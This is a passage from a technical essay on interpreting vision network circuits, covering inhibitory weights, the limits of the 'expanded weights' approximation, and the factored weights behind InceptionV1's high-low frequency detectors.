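A negative bias also makes a neuron more selective. Comparing two versions of a curve detector that should ignore tilted curves can show what negative weights add. Input P responds most to curves in the right orientation and input Q to tilted ones, but each also responds a little to the other's preferred curve. One version uses a negative bias and computes max(0, P − 0.6), while the other uses a negative weight on Q and computes max(0, P − 0.8Q).

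| Image | P | Q | Output with bias | Output with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct curve | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.84 |
| Correct curve, faint | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Tilted curve | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tilted curve, high contrast | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

The bias gives the right answer at normal contrast, but it misses the faint curve and accepts the high-contrast tilted one. Inhibition works at every contrast because it compares the two inputs with each other, not one of them with a fixed number.

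The real curve detectors in mixed3b appear to use inhibition this way. Olah and colleagues found that early curve detectors with opposing orientations inhibit them at every point along the curve. *Curve Detectors* reports that, in tests with drawn curves, the detectors' responses depend little on brightness and colour, which would be hard to achieve with a high threshold alone.

Inhibition could also explain why the curve detectors in mixed3b have no "echoes", the article's term for the weak responses of mixed3a curve detectors to curves rotated by 180 degrees. A reversed curve would weakly activate the mixed3a neurons that excite a given mixed3b detector, but it would strongly activate the ones that inhibit it. The sum would then be negative, and the ReLU would remove the echo.

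### What a weight does on real photographs

A weight has an effect only when its input fires, so its importance also depends on how often that happens. An input with a weight of −2 and an activation of 1 at 1% of positions contributes −0.02 on average. An input with a weight of −0.2 and an activation of 1 at half of all positions contributes −0.1.

*Curve Detectors* multiplies each weight by the input's activation to find which neurons in mixed3a caused a particular response in mixed3b. It justifies this by describing the pre-activation as a linear function of mixed3a. That is only approximately true for the curve detectors, because they are all in the 5×5 branch, whose bottleneck has a ReLU.

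The article also reports that neuron 379 in mixed3b, a curve detector, has an average pre-activation of about −200 across the ImageNet photographs and fires in only 11% of cases. Such a low average must come from a negative bias, inhibition, or both. Inhibition seems to cause much of it, because pre-activations near zero tend to come from straight lines or images without arcs, while the most negative ones come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The bias is the same in every image, so it can't cause that difference.

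Much of this inhibition has no effect on the output, since a neuron with a pre-activation of −200 would stay off even without a connection that contributes −50. In the earlier example, z = A − 1.5B − 0.4, the large negative weight would never affect the output if A and B never occurred together. How often they occur together depends on the photographs, so we can't determine it from the weights alone.

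Training still gives some reason to take large negative weights seriously. A weight's gradient is zero whenever its input is inactive or the later neuron's ReLU outputs zero. A weight that never affected the output on any training photograph would get no gradient, and any weight decay would gradually shrink it. So a large negative weight probably affected the output on some photographs, at least earlier in training, though perhaps not on many.

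### Experiments on inhibition

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) argue in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* that the usual style of circuit explanation neglects inhibition. They say that explaining a rabbit detector as a combination of leg, ear and eye detectors is fundamentally incomplete, because about half the weights in a typical deep network are negative. In their theory, each feature has an "inhibitory surround", a set of things it must not respond to, which makes selective responses possible. They supported the theory with "virtual lesioning" experiments on the inhibitory connections of deep vision networks.

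The images that give a neuron its most negative pre-activations only partly show how it is inhibited. For z = A − 1.5B − 0.4, these images have B on and A off, so the ReLU would output zero even without B. They show what B responds to, but not which mistaken activations it prevents.

Hamblin et al. (2024) proposed studying "maximally tense images" instead, which strongly excite and inhibit a neuron at the same time. In the example, these are images with both A and B on, where removing B would turn the neuron on. The experiments used InceptionV1 and included curve detector 379. One visualization technique splits an image into the parts that excite the neuron and the parts that inhibit it. Another, the "attribution atlas", maps the different ways images can excite or inhibit it.

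This is a practical way to check whether a negative weight has a purpose, but it isn't conclusive, because superposition produces the same pattern. When unrelated features share neurons, one can inhibit another by accident, and an image that contains both shows the same tension as one in which the inhibition is useful.

Another approach is to remove all the inputs of one sign. *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models* (Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce, ICLR 2026) does this in networks trained on ImageNet and examines how the feature visualizations change. Removing positive inputs disrupted the structure of objects, whereas removing negative inputs mainly altered the texture of the background. This suggests that the networks use inhibition largely to take account of context, a broader role than sharpening one curve detector against another.

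The difference disappeared in networks whose activation functions don't set negative values to zero. For some of these functions, such as tanh, this is because flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. The sign of a single outgoing weight is therefore arbitrary. With a ReLU, the same flip changes the output, so "excites" and "inhibits" describe a real property of the network.

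In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) built on Hamblin's pruning work to extract a separate circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 output categories. They scored every connection by its contribution to the category's output unit and removed the lowest-scoring ones. They then measured how well the remaining circuit performed the unit's function, which they call circuit substitution accuracy. The median circuit needed only 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the accuracy it had before pruning.

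Removing connections often improved accuracy. At its best point, the median circuit reached 188% of its unpruned accuracy, with a median of 13.3% of connections left. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. A circuit for one category could then do better without most of its competitors. Categories shared from less than 1% to more than 99% of their circuitry, so interference would be much greater for some than for others.

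The improvement doesn't establish this explanation, because the pruning removed low-scoring connections of either sign and so didn't isolate inhibition. A unit that has lost inhibitory inputs might also recognize more photographs of its own category because it fires more on everything, which would count as an improvement under any measure that gave too little weight to false alarms. In a conference abstract on the same circuits, Andrade (2025) describes choosing the pruning level on one set of photographs and testing the circuits on new ones. This guards against circuits that work only on the photographs used to select them, but not against extra false alarms. A more direct test would remove only negative connections, compare the result with removing positive connections that have equally high scores, and count the false alarms in both cases.

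## Expanded weights: multiplying connections through intermediate layers

A kernel slice covers only one convolution. Many neurons in mixed3a and mixed3b sit behind a bottleneck, so even their connections to the previous layer pass through two convolutions. The path from conv2d2 to such a neuron in mixed3b can pass through four convolutions. *Visualizing Weights* handles these paths with "expanded weights", which it defines as the result of multiplying adjacent weight matrices, "potentially ignoring non-linearities". The product combines several steps into one set of kernel slices, which a researcher can draw and label like any other. It usually omits every ReLU along the way, which hardly affects the reading for some neurons but makes a strong connection disappear for others.

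### Multiplying the weights

Without ReLUs and biases, two successive layers with weights W₁ and W₂ turn an input x into W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x. The expanded weights are the matrix W₂W₁. The entry that connects input neuron c to output neuron k is a sum over the intermediate neurons m:

E(c, k) = Σ_m W₁(c, m) · W₂(m, k)

Each term corresponds to a path from c to k through one intermediate neuron and equals the product of the two weights on that path. Suppose a neuron that detects grey has input weights of 1 from G1 and 0.5 from G2, which are also grey detectors. Red and blue detectors in the layer before G1 and G2 inhibit both of them.

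| Input | Weight to G1 | Weight to G2 | Expanded weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −2 | −1 | (−2 × 1) + (−1 × 0.5) = −2.5 |
| Blue | −1 | −4 | (−1 × 1) + (−4 × 0.5) = −3 |

A diagram of the output neuron's direct weights would show only G1 and G2. The expanded weights show that it responds to the absence of colour, and that blue counts slightly more than red.

In a convolution, each weight also has an offset, and the offsets along a path add up. If the first weight looks one position to the left and the second looks two positions to the left, the path as a whole looks three positions to the left. The expanded weight at offset w therefore adds up every pair of offsets u and v whose sum is w:

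E(w, c, k) = Σ_m Σ_{u+v=w} W₁(u, c, m) · W₂(v, m, k)

This amounts to convolving the two kernel slices for each intermediate channel and adding the results. For example, in a single row of weights with one intermediate channel, convolving (1, 2, 1), which blurs, with (1, 0, −1), which takes the difference between left and right, gives the expanded slice (1, 2, 0, −2, −1). Slices of width k₁ and k₂ give an expanded slice of width k₁ + k₂ − 1, so two 5×5 convolutions give a 9×9 slice.

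Pooling widens the slices further because it moves two positions at a time. A neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b that receives input through the 5×5 branch of mixed3a covers 9×9 positions on the two layers' shared grid. This becomes 19×19 on conv2d2's finer grid, before the pooling, or 361 weights for each pair of neurons.

Multiplying the weights also removes part of the scale problem that affects rankings by weight size. If an intermediate neuron's incoming weights become ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller, the product along every path through it stays the same. But the scale of the input neurons at the start of the path remains arbitrary.

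### Computing the product with gradients

The circuits researchers generally computed expanded weights by taking gradients through the model instead of multiplying the arrays directly. They first removed each nonlinear operation or replaced it with the closest linear one. A linear function's gradient consists of its coefficients and is the same everywhere, so any input image will do, even a blank one. The gradient of an output neuron's pre-activation with respect to an earlier layer is that neuron's set of expanded weights, and one backward pass computes the weights for every neuron in the earlier layer. *Visualizing Weights* mentions that researchers using this method don't need to know how the model file stores its weights.

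The GitHub user ProGamerGov (2020) implemented expanded weights for Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch. According to the discussion of that code, people using it can replace ReLUs with layers that return their input unchanged, and max pooling with average pooling. The code computes the gradient of the output neuron at the centre of the grid with respect to the whole earlier grid. Most of this gradient is zero because the neuron depends on only a small area, so the code crops it to the part that contains weights.

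When ProGamerGov cropped a 5×5 slice from a 14×14 grid, the crop was off by one position, so it lost a row and a column of weights and included a row and a column of padding instead. Half the difference between 14 and 5 is 4.5, which Python's rounding function rounds down to 4, although it rounds 3.5, 5.5 and 11.5 up. The crop therefore worked for other grid sizes, but every mixed4 layer is 14×14. A reviewer suggested always rounding up. The error is easy to miss in a picture, and it would make a symmetrical slice look lopsided.

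Average pooling is a reasonable substitute for max pooling. If each of the nine positions in the window has the largest activation equally often, each gets a ninth of the weight on average, which is what average pooling gives it. A weight of 0.5 after the pooling becomes nine weights of about 0.056. These add up to the correct 0.5 when the input neuron is equally active at all nine positions, but when only one position is active, average pooling understates the contribution by a factor of nine.

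This substitution may also help explain the odd smoothness of expanded weights across many layers. *Visualizing Weights* shows smooth blobs and lobes in the slices from conv2d1 to neuron 268 in mixed3b, compares them to drawings of electron orbitals, and reports that such smoothness is typical. It calls the pattern hard to interpret but suggestive of rich spatial structure. Some of the smoothness follows from the arithmetic, because average pooling spreads each weight over neighbouring positions and more paths lead to the middle of a slice than to its edge. With three successive kernels of width 3, the numbers of paths to the seven positions are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. Computing the same slices for an untrained network with random weights would show how much of the pattern comes from training.

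### Skipping the bottlenecks

The circuits researchers used expanded weights most often to skip bottlenecks. *Visualizing Weights* explains that a bottleneck compresses so much information into so few channels that they are often polysemantic, and labelling them is less useful than labelling the wider layer before them. Olah and colleagues describe the convolutions into and out of the bottleneck as a single low-rank weight matrix. So in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, the weights from mixed3a's 256 neurons to all 96 output neurons are mixtures of 32 patterns, one for each bottleneck channel.

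Some regularities in expanded weights may therefore come from the architecture. If two input neurons have the same weights into the bottleneck, their expanded slices to every neuron in the branch are identical. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* notes that a 1×1 convolution followed by a 3×3 convolution closely resembles the factorization it applies to the weights, and that the bottleneck may therefore be one reason the factors are so clear. It also reports similar factors in networks without this bottleneck, which suggests that the bottleneck doesn't create them.

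Skipping a bottleneck ignores only one ReLU, but that ReLU can matter a great deal when the channels are polysemantic. Consider a bottleneck with two channels and an output neuron that subtracts the second from the first:

channel 1 = max(0, curve + colour)

channel 2 = max(0, colour − texture)

output = channel 1 − channel 2

The expanded weights are 1 for curve, 0 for colour and 1 for texture. The colour weight is 0 because its contributions through the two channels cancel, but colour can still affect the output when the ReLU sets one of the channels to 0. For example, if an image has no curve, a colour activation of 1 and a texture activation of 2, channel 1 is 1 and the ReLU sets channel 2 to 0, so the output is 1. Without the colour, both channels would be 0 and so would the output.

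A different bottleneck, with one channel for curve and one for texture, would have the same expanded weights, and colour would never affect its output. We can't distinguish these two networks from the product alone, because it doesn't show which mixtures of inputs the ReLUs act on.

The error in InceptionV1's expanded weights depends on how often the bottleneck's ReLUs output zero. The expanded weights are exact for channels that stay positive at every position in every photograph. It would be easy to measure how often each of the 32 channels is zero by running a few thousand photographs through the network.

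### A neuron that looks for the absence of colour

The published example of a successful expansion is neuron 208 in mixed3b, which detects black and white in the centre of its field of view. Its strongest weights come from mixed3a's black-and-white detectors, and *Visualizing Weights* shows five of these detectors in a diagram. The five have similar labels, so the diagram doesn't make clear why the neuron needs so many.

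The article then expands the weights back to conv2d2 and shows the 18 strongest slices, sorted into two rows by a factorization of the weights. Together they show that the neuron detects the absence of colour in the centre. The neuron has positive weights from the mixed3a detectors, which have mostly negative weights from colour detectors, so the products are mostly negative. Several of the mixed3a detectors each respond to the absence of particular colours, and adding the paths through them shows that the neuron responds to the absence of colour in general.

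The expansion ignores several nonlinear steps. Neuron 208's number places it in the 3×3 branch of mixed3b, and the black-and-white detectors are in the 5×5 branch of mixed3a. A path from conv2d2 to neuron 208 through one of these detectors crosses a normalization step, a max pooling step and three ReLUs, one in each of the two bottlenecks and one at the detector. The result could still be right because the main paths all have the same sign. If some ReLUs on those paths output zero, the inhibition would be weaker but couldn't become excitation.

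The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because colour has no further effect through the black-and-white detectors once they are off. The expanded weights are therefore most useful here for describing what happens when a little colour enters a grey patch.

### What the approximation assumes

Because a ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, multiplying by 1 or 0 has the same effect. For an input x, let D(x) be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each intermediate neuron whose gate is open and a 0 for each one whose gate is shut. Two layers with biases b₁ and b₂ then compute:

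z₂ = W₂ · D(x) · (W₁x + b₁) + b₂

If a small change in x doesn't open or shut any gate, z₂ changes by W₂D(x)W₁ times that change. This matrix is the true local connection between the layers for that input. The expanded weights W₂W₁ are the special case in which every gate is open, so D(x) is the identity.

In a convolution, an intermediate neuron has a separate gate at each position. The pre-activation of one neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b depends on 32 bottleneck channels at 25 positions, so there are 800 gates. The expanded weights describe one of the 2⁸⁰⁰ possible combinations of open and closed gates. The biases help determine which combination occurs, but the expanded weights don't include them.

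*High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that removing the nonlinearities is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior". It justifies the practice as giving an intuition about counterfactual influence, meaning how the later neurons would have been affected had the intermediate neurons fired. This amounts to assuming that every intermediate neuron is active. That is reasonable for a single path, but a sum over many paths may describe a situation that no image can produce, because some intermediate neurons never fire together.

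Expanded weights can also be useful as an average. Suppose the gate of intermediate neuron m is open in a fraction p_m of cases. The average local connection from c to k is then:

Σ_m p_m · W₁(c, m) · W₂(m, k)

If every gate is open equally often, p_m is the same number p for all of them, and the sum equals p times the expanded weight. The expanded weights then give the correct signs and relative sizes of the average connections, but not their overall scale. With one layer of gates, this holds even if the gates don't open independently, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

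Unequal rates can reverse the sign. Suppose two paths connect the same pair of neurons:

| | Path 1 | Path 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the weights | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| How often the gate is open | 5% | 50% | |
| Average contribution | 0.05 | −0.4 | −0.35 |

The expanded weight is 0.2, so a diagram would show weak excitation. But on average, the input neuron inhibits the output neuron, and this inhibition is stronger than the excitation the diagram would show. Low rates like path 1's are plausible, since curve detector 379 in mixed3b fires in only 11% of cases.

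Across several layers, a path is open only when all its gates are open. If the gates open independently with probability p, a path with r gates is open with probability pʳ. This is a problem in InceptionV1 even when every gate opens at the same rate, because branches contain different numbers of ReLUs. A path from conv2d2 to a neuron in mixed3b's 5×5 branch crosses two ReLUs before the final sum if it goes through mixed3a's 1×1 branch, and three if it goes through mixed3a's 3×3 or 5×5 branch.

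Suppose one path has three gates and a weight product of 1, and another has two gates and a product of −0.5, so the expanded weight is 0.5. If each gate is independently open 40% of the time, the paths contribute 0.064 and −0.08 on average, for a total of −0.016, which has the opposite sign from the expanded weight. Expanded weights that skip only one bottleneck avoid this problem because every path in that branch crosses exactly one ReLU.

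### When the input controls the gate

These averages don't account for the input neuron's own effect on whether the gates along its paths are open. Suppose A affects C through an intermediate neuron B, which also receives 0.5 from elsewhere. If A excites B and B excites C, each with a weight of 1, the expanded weight from A to C is 1. If A inhibits B and B inhibits C, each with a weight of −1, the expanded weight is also 1. In both cases, let A's activation rise from 0 to 2.

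| | B before | B after | Change in C's pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A excites B, B excites C | 0.5 | 2.5 | +2 |
| A inhibits B, B inhibits C | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

In the second case, A can only remove inhibition that B was already supplying, so A has no effect if B was already off. Expanded weights therefore tend to overstate paths that begin with inhibition, compared with paths that begin with excitation. To get a fair average, a researcher would have to measure how often each gate is open on images where the input neuron is active, and even that would miss gates that A shuts before its activation has finished rising.

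Whatever these rates are, closing gates removes paths from the sum but never changes a path's sign. The local connection therefore always lies between the total of the negative paths and the total of the positive ones. If all the paths have the same sign, the expanded weight has the correct sign for every image in which the connection is nonzero.

Showing the positive and negative totals separately would reveal some of the cancellations that a single number hides. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* mentions treating positive and negative influences separately when it approximates connections between distant layers. In a wide network, however, the range between the two totals may be too broad to be informative. With 256 paths whose products are randomly 0.01 or −0.01, the positive total would be about 1.28 and the negative one about −1.28. Almost every pair of neurons would look as if it might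 have a strong positive or negative connection.

### A boundary detector whose inputs cancel

*Visualizing Weights* includes a clear case where its own method fails. Neuron 345 in mixed3b detects vertical boundaries between objects, partly by using high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a, which respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. Because the finer texture can be on either side of a boundary, the neuron has positive weights from detectors for both directions.

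Neuron 89 in conv2d2 responds to fine texture. It strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors, exciting them when it fires on one side and inhibiting them when it fires on the other. The sides are reversed for detectors that prefer the opposite direction. When *Visualizing Weights* multiplies the weights through to the boundary detector, the excitation from one group of detectors cancels the inhibition from the other, and the influence of neuron 89 almost disappears. Fine texture both excites and inhibits the boundary detector depending on the context, but the expanded weights make it look irrelevant.

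A model with two inputs is enough to reproduce the problem. Let L be the amount of fine texture on the left and R the amount on the right. One detector computes ReLU(L − R), another computes ReLU(R − L), and the boundary neuron adds them:

ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L) = |L − R|

The path from L through the first detector has a product of 1, and the path through the second has a product of −1, so the expanded weight of L is 0. The same is true of R. Both inputs therefore appear to have no effect on the neuron, even though its output measures how much they differ.

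| L | R | First detector | Second detector | Output | Change in output if L rises by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |

The problem arises even when the two gates open equally often, as they do if fine texture is on the left as often as on the right. The average local connection really is zero in that case, but whenever L and R differ, the true connection is either 1 or −1. The expanded weights describe a situation in which both gates are open, which never occurs because the two detectors can't be on at the same time.

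The same arithmetic applies to many conv2d1 neurons, which are among the simplest in the network and detect an edge regardless of which side is dark. Each combines two conv2d0 neurons whose weights are roughly negatives of each other. Expanding the conv2d1 neuron's weights back to the pixels would add a pattern to its negative and leave almost nothing, even though the neuron depends entirely on the pixels.

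Cancellation is therefore a risk wherever a network combines detectors for opposite cases to make a neuron insensitive to some difference, such as which side is darker or more finely textured. An expanded weight near zero can mean either that no important path connects the two neurons or that strong paths of opposite sign cancel out.

A researcher can tell the difference by keeping the intermediate neurons in the diagram. Expanding the boundary detector's weights separately through each group of high-low frequency detectors would produce two strong slices with opposite patterns. The researcher must already have identified the groups, so this works better for checking a known circuit than for finding an unknown one. *Visualizing Weights* suggests other remedies that account for the gates, such as computing the gradient for a particular image or finding the largest gradient that any image can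 produce between two neurons.

### How closely expanded weights match the network

No one appears to have published a measurement of how well expanded weights agree with real gradients or ablations in InceptionV1. Neurons 208 and 345 show that the method can both succeed and fail, but two chosen examples aren't enough to estimate how often it does either.

Hamblin and colleagues ran the closest experiment, a pruning study in which gradient scores identified the kernel slices a neuron depends on better than weight size did. The three gradient scores performed about equally well, and they outperformed weight size even in a version of AlexNet trained to have many small weights.

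This result isn't direct evidence against expanded weights, because ranking by size scores each slice alone. Hamblin and colleagues give the example of a large connection that reaches the target neuron only through a tiny one. Ranking by size would keep the large connection, but multiplying the two weights would correctly give the path a small value. Expanded weights therefore have some of the advantages of a gradient score, though they leave out the gates and the activations.

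The same experiment could be adapted to test them. A researcher would compute a gradient score twice with the same activations, once with the real gates and once with every gate open, and remove slices in the order each score gives. Hamblin and colleagues pruned at 13 levels, keeping between 99% and 0.1% of the slices. If pruning by either score preserved responses about equally well at all 13 levels, ignoring the gates would be mostly harmless for finding important connections. A simpler test would compare the expanded weight between many pairs of neurons with the average gradient over a few thousand photographs and count how often the signs differ.

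In *clip enrichment circuits*, the students Hough, Liu and Ryan used expanded weights without such a test. They studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and ranked units by the overall size of the expanded slice. For a woolly-hat unit that feeds into a hat detector, the most positive connections came from units for domes and clothes racks, and the most negative from units for sombreros and boots. They inferred that the hat detector may get some of its roundness from dome detection. This is plausible, but a positive product only shows that such a path exists, and they didn't report removing the dome unit to see whether anything changed.

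A path through the weights can exist but carry little of a channel's input. CLIP's image network adds the output of each block of convolutions to a shortcut that carries the earlier activations forward. Hough, Liu and Ryan took the feature visualization of each channel in the last layer and measured how much of the channel's input came through each route. For about 86% of the channels, the shortcut supplied over 90% of the input. Expanded weights through the convolutions in that block would explain only a small part of what those channels do on those images, however large and meaningful the slices looked. The students were unsure how accurate measurements on feature visualizations were, and proposed repeating them with photographs.

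Later interpretability work on language models often drops the requirement that a connection be the same for every input. An attribution graph, for example, shows which components affected each other while a model processed one particular text. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied these graphs mainly to avoid weights that are side effects of features sharing neurons. The drawback is that each graph explains only one example, whereas expanded weights are meant to describe the whole network.

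Another option is to change the network so that the product needs no approximation. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) studies layers that don't apply ReLU or any other function to each neuron separately, so a single three-dimensional array of weights describes each layer exactly.

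## High-low frequency detectors: a circuit read from factored weights

Expanded weights are easiest to trust when they skip only one bottleneck. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, by Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and three colleagues, uses such weights to explain 15 neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across an image, so it is high in fur and low in a blurred background.

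High-low frequency detectors were appealing partly because nobody had expected them. By contrast, neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in animals, and it is easy to guess how a network could build one from edges. The researchers worried that the circuits approach might work only for such intuitive features.

### Evidence for what the neurons detect

The feature visualizations of these neurons all show a fine pattern next to a smooth one, with the dividing line at various angles. When the researchers generated a varied batch of visualizations for neuron 136, every image showed this contrast in frequency.

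Photographs gave a similar result. Neuron 136 responded strongly to the lattice of a microphone, the head feathers of a hummingbird and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick, often against a blurry background. It also responded to brushed metal beside the shiny screen of an MP3 player, and to the text of a watermark. The researchers therefore distinguish these neurons from boundary detectors, because the frequency can change where no object ends.

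For a more controlled test, they drew artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarser one on the other. They varied the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies, then plotted each neuron's response. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full 360 degrees. The full circle is necessary because a vertical dividing line can have the fine pattern on its left or its right, and these are different cases.

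None of this evidence depends on the weights. It is less good at ruling out responses to other features, because the artificial images contain only what the researchers already suspected, and the visualizations and photographs show only what excites a neuron most. All three methods could miss a weaker response to something unrelated.

### Two possible origins of the orientation

The researchers considered two ways a mixed3a neuron could acquire its preferred direction. In the first, the previous layer, conv2d2, already has neurons that respond to a change in frequency in a particular direction, and the mixed3a neuron passes on or refines their output, much as the curve detectors in mixed3b refine those in mixed3a. The article calls this "Equivariant→Equivariant".

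Alternatively, conv2d2 might have neurons that respond to fine or smooth texture at any orientation. The mixed3a neuron would then get its direction from where its weights for these inputs are positive and where they are negative. The article calls this "Invariant→Equivariant". The two explanations predict different weights.

| | Oriented inputs | Unoriented inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Main inputs to detectors with different directions | Mostly different neurons | The same neurons |
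| Typical kernel slice | A positive stripe along the dividing line | Positive on one side, negative on the other |

Most of the weights into neuron 110 fall into two groups. Some inputs excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, while others do the opposite. Neurons 136 and 112 have the same eight strong inputs in the same two groups, but their weights are arranged at different angles. One group appears to detect fine textures and the other smooth ones. This matches the prediction for unoriented inputs, and the researchers report the same two groups for all the high-low frequency detectors. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) uses this circuit as its simplest example of a weight pattern that rotates from one neuron to the next.

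The columns of weights often have relative sizes of 1, 2 and 1, which reminded the researchers of a Sobel filter. A Sobel filter is a standard edge detector that subtracts the brightness on one side from the brightness on the other, counting the middle row twice. Neuron 110 compares texture in a similar way. Neighbouring positions in its 3×3 window are eight pixels apart, so the patches it compares have centres 16 pixels apart.

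### The high-frequency and low-frequency factors

To check that the two groups were real, the researchers applied one-sided non-negative matrix factorization to the weights. For six of the detectors, they approximated the weight from input c to detector k as:

W(u, v, c, k) ≈ S_HF(u, v, k) · H_HF(c) + S_LF(u, v, k) · H_LF(c)

All six detectors share the channel parts of the high-frequency and low-frequency factors, H_HF and H_LF, and differ only in the spatial parts, S_HF and S_LF. The detectors have 10,368 expanded weights (192 inputs × 9 positions × 6 detectors), which the factorization replaces with 384 channel numbers and 108 spatial numbers.

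The spatial parts are nearly mirror images of each other in sign. Where the high-frequency factor excites a detector, the low-frequency factor inhibits it, and vice versa. For a detector of fine texture on the left, a simplified version of the pre-activation is:

z = (H_left − H_right) + (L_right − L_left) + bias

H and L are the activations of the two factors on each side. If the texture is the same everywhere, H_left equals H_right and L_left equals L_right, so everything except the bias cancels. This lets the neuron respond only to a difference between the sides, not to how fine the texture is overall.

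The factors' responses to images are better evidence that the weights contain two groups than the factorization itself, because a two-factor factorization always returns two factors and the article doesn't report how much of the weights they reproduce. The researchers measured each factor's response to artificial images that each had a single frequency, varying the frequency and rotating the pattern. Rotating the pattern had little effect on either factor's response. Averaged over all angles, the high-frequency factor responded to short wavelengths and the low-frequency factor to long ones. The factorization used only the weights, so nothing in the procedure forced the factors to respond to images in this orderly way.

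This test supports the labels of the two factors more strongly than the claim that their inputs are unoriented. An image with a single frequency contains no transition, so it can't show whether an input already prefers transitions in one direction. The evidence against such a preference comes from the weights. The test also measured whole factors, and a factor could respond equally at every rotation even if its members preferred different angles that balanced out.

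The published lists give only the five largest channel weights in each factor, which run from 0.93 down to 0.55 for high frequency and from 0.44 to 0.34 for low frequency. The fifth low-frequency weight is still 77% of the first, so that factor probably includes many more neurons than the five shown.

The high-frequency factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, so "high frequency" is a good but not quite complete description of it. The researchers suggest that this colour response may be why the high-frequency side of the detectors' feature visualizations contains only those colours.

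### An input that already has spatial structure

Neuron 181 in conv2d2 is an exception to the division, because it detects contrasts in texture and seems to have spatial structure of its own. If neuron 70 in mixed3a got its orientation from this neuron, the weights connecting them should form a solid positive stripe down the middle. Instead, they resemble the weights from the other high-frequency inputs, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall.

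For example, a row of (0.6, 0.1, −0.4) in the slice would be the sum of (0.5, 0, −0.5), which compares the two sides, and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which adds a little excitation wherever neuron 181 fires. The first part fits the explanation in which the inputs are unoriented, but the second could pass on some of neuron 181's own spatial preference.

The researchers suggest that neuron 181 may respond more strongly to fine patterns. Measuring its response to the images they used for the two factors would test this. Even if they are right, the case shows that the factorization can assign a neuron to a group without capturing everything the neuron detects.

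### How mixed3b uses the detectors

The researchers ranked mixed3b's neurons by the L2 norm of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top 20 are involved in some form of boundary detection. Across mixed3b, the detectors also contribute to neurons for bumps, divots, lines and curves, and to at least one neuron each for center-surround arrangements, patterns and textures.

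Boundary detection is therefore the largest single use in this ranking, but most of the top 20 neurons do something else. To judge whether eight is a high number, we would need to know how common boundary detectors are in mixed3b. If they made up a tenth of the layer, 20 randomly chosen neurons would include about two. The ranking also depends on the arbitrary scale of each neuron's weights.

The weights show fairly clearly how the boundary detectors use this information. Neuron 345 is the vertical boundary detector whose expanded weights cancel. Its positive weights from detectors for both directions of change lie along a vertical line. Detectors for edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines also excite it, so a change in texture is only one of its cues.

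Negative weights, by contrast, let some high-low frequency detectors inhibit neuron 314, which detects a double boundary. They inhibit it at angles where the object should continue without a break. A change in texture there suggests an unwanted boundary and lowers the neuron's pre-activation.

### What the bottleneck's ReLU could hide

The researchers admit that removing the nonlinearities is not a great approximation, but this affects only part of this account. They measured the responses of the detectors and the factors in the real network, with all its nonlinear steps. They use the approximation to explain how the factors produce the detectors, where they leave out the ReLU in the bottleneck between them. When they extend the factorization back to conv2d1, they also leave out the ReLU in conv2d2.

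Even with only one ReLU, different mechanisms can have the same expanded weights. Suppose one bottleneck has a single channel that computes max(0, H − L) at each position, and the detector subtracts the channel's value on the right from its value on the left. Another bottleneck has separate channels for H and L, and the detector computes (H_left − L_left) − (H_right − L_right). Removing the ReLU gives both the same perfectly symmetric expanded weights, but the actual circuits respond differently to images.

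| Left side | Right side | One shared channel | Two separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine (H = 1) | Smooth (L = 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Fine (H = 1) | Neither (H = L = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Neither (H = L = 0) | Smooth (L = 1) | 0 | 1 |

In the network with separate channels, smooth texture on the right counts as evidence. The network with a shared channel detects fine texture on the left that is missing on the right, and smooth texture on the right adds nothing unless fine texture is there too. The published weights would fit either network or a mixture. Testing the detectors on images with texture on only one side would help distinguish the two networks.

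The shared channel also shows how a bottleneck could make the factors look unusually symmetric. If a channel combines H and L with opposite signs, the two factors automatically receive opposite spatial weights. This adds to the researchers' concern that the bottleneck may make the factors clearer. But the bottleneck doesn't force the weights into two factors. In mixed3a's 3×3 branch, where these detectors are, it has 96 channels, enough for far more than two independent patterns.

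### The same detectors in other networks

The researchers responded to the concern about the bottleneck mainly by repeating the analysis in other networks. In AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, they found individual neurons that resemble the high-low frequency detectors. When they factored the weights of such detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, they again found one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor with nearly symmetric spatial weights.

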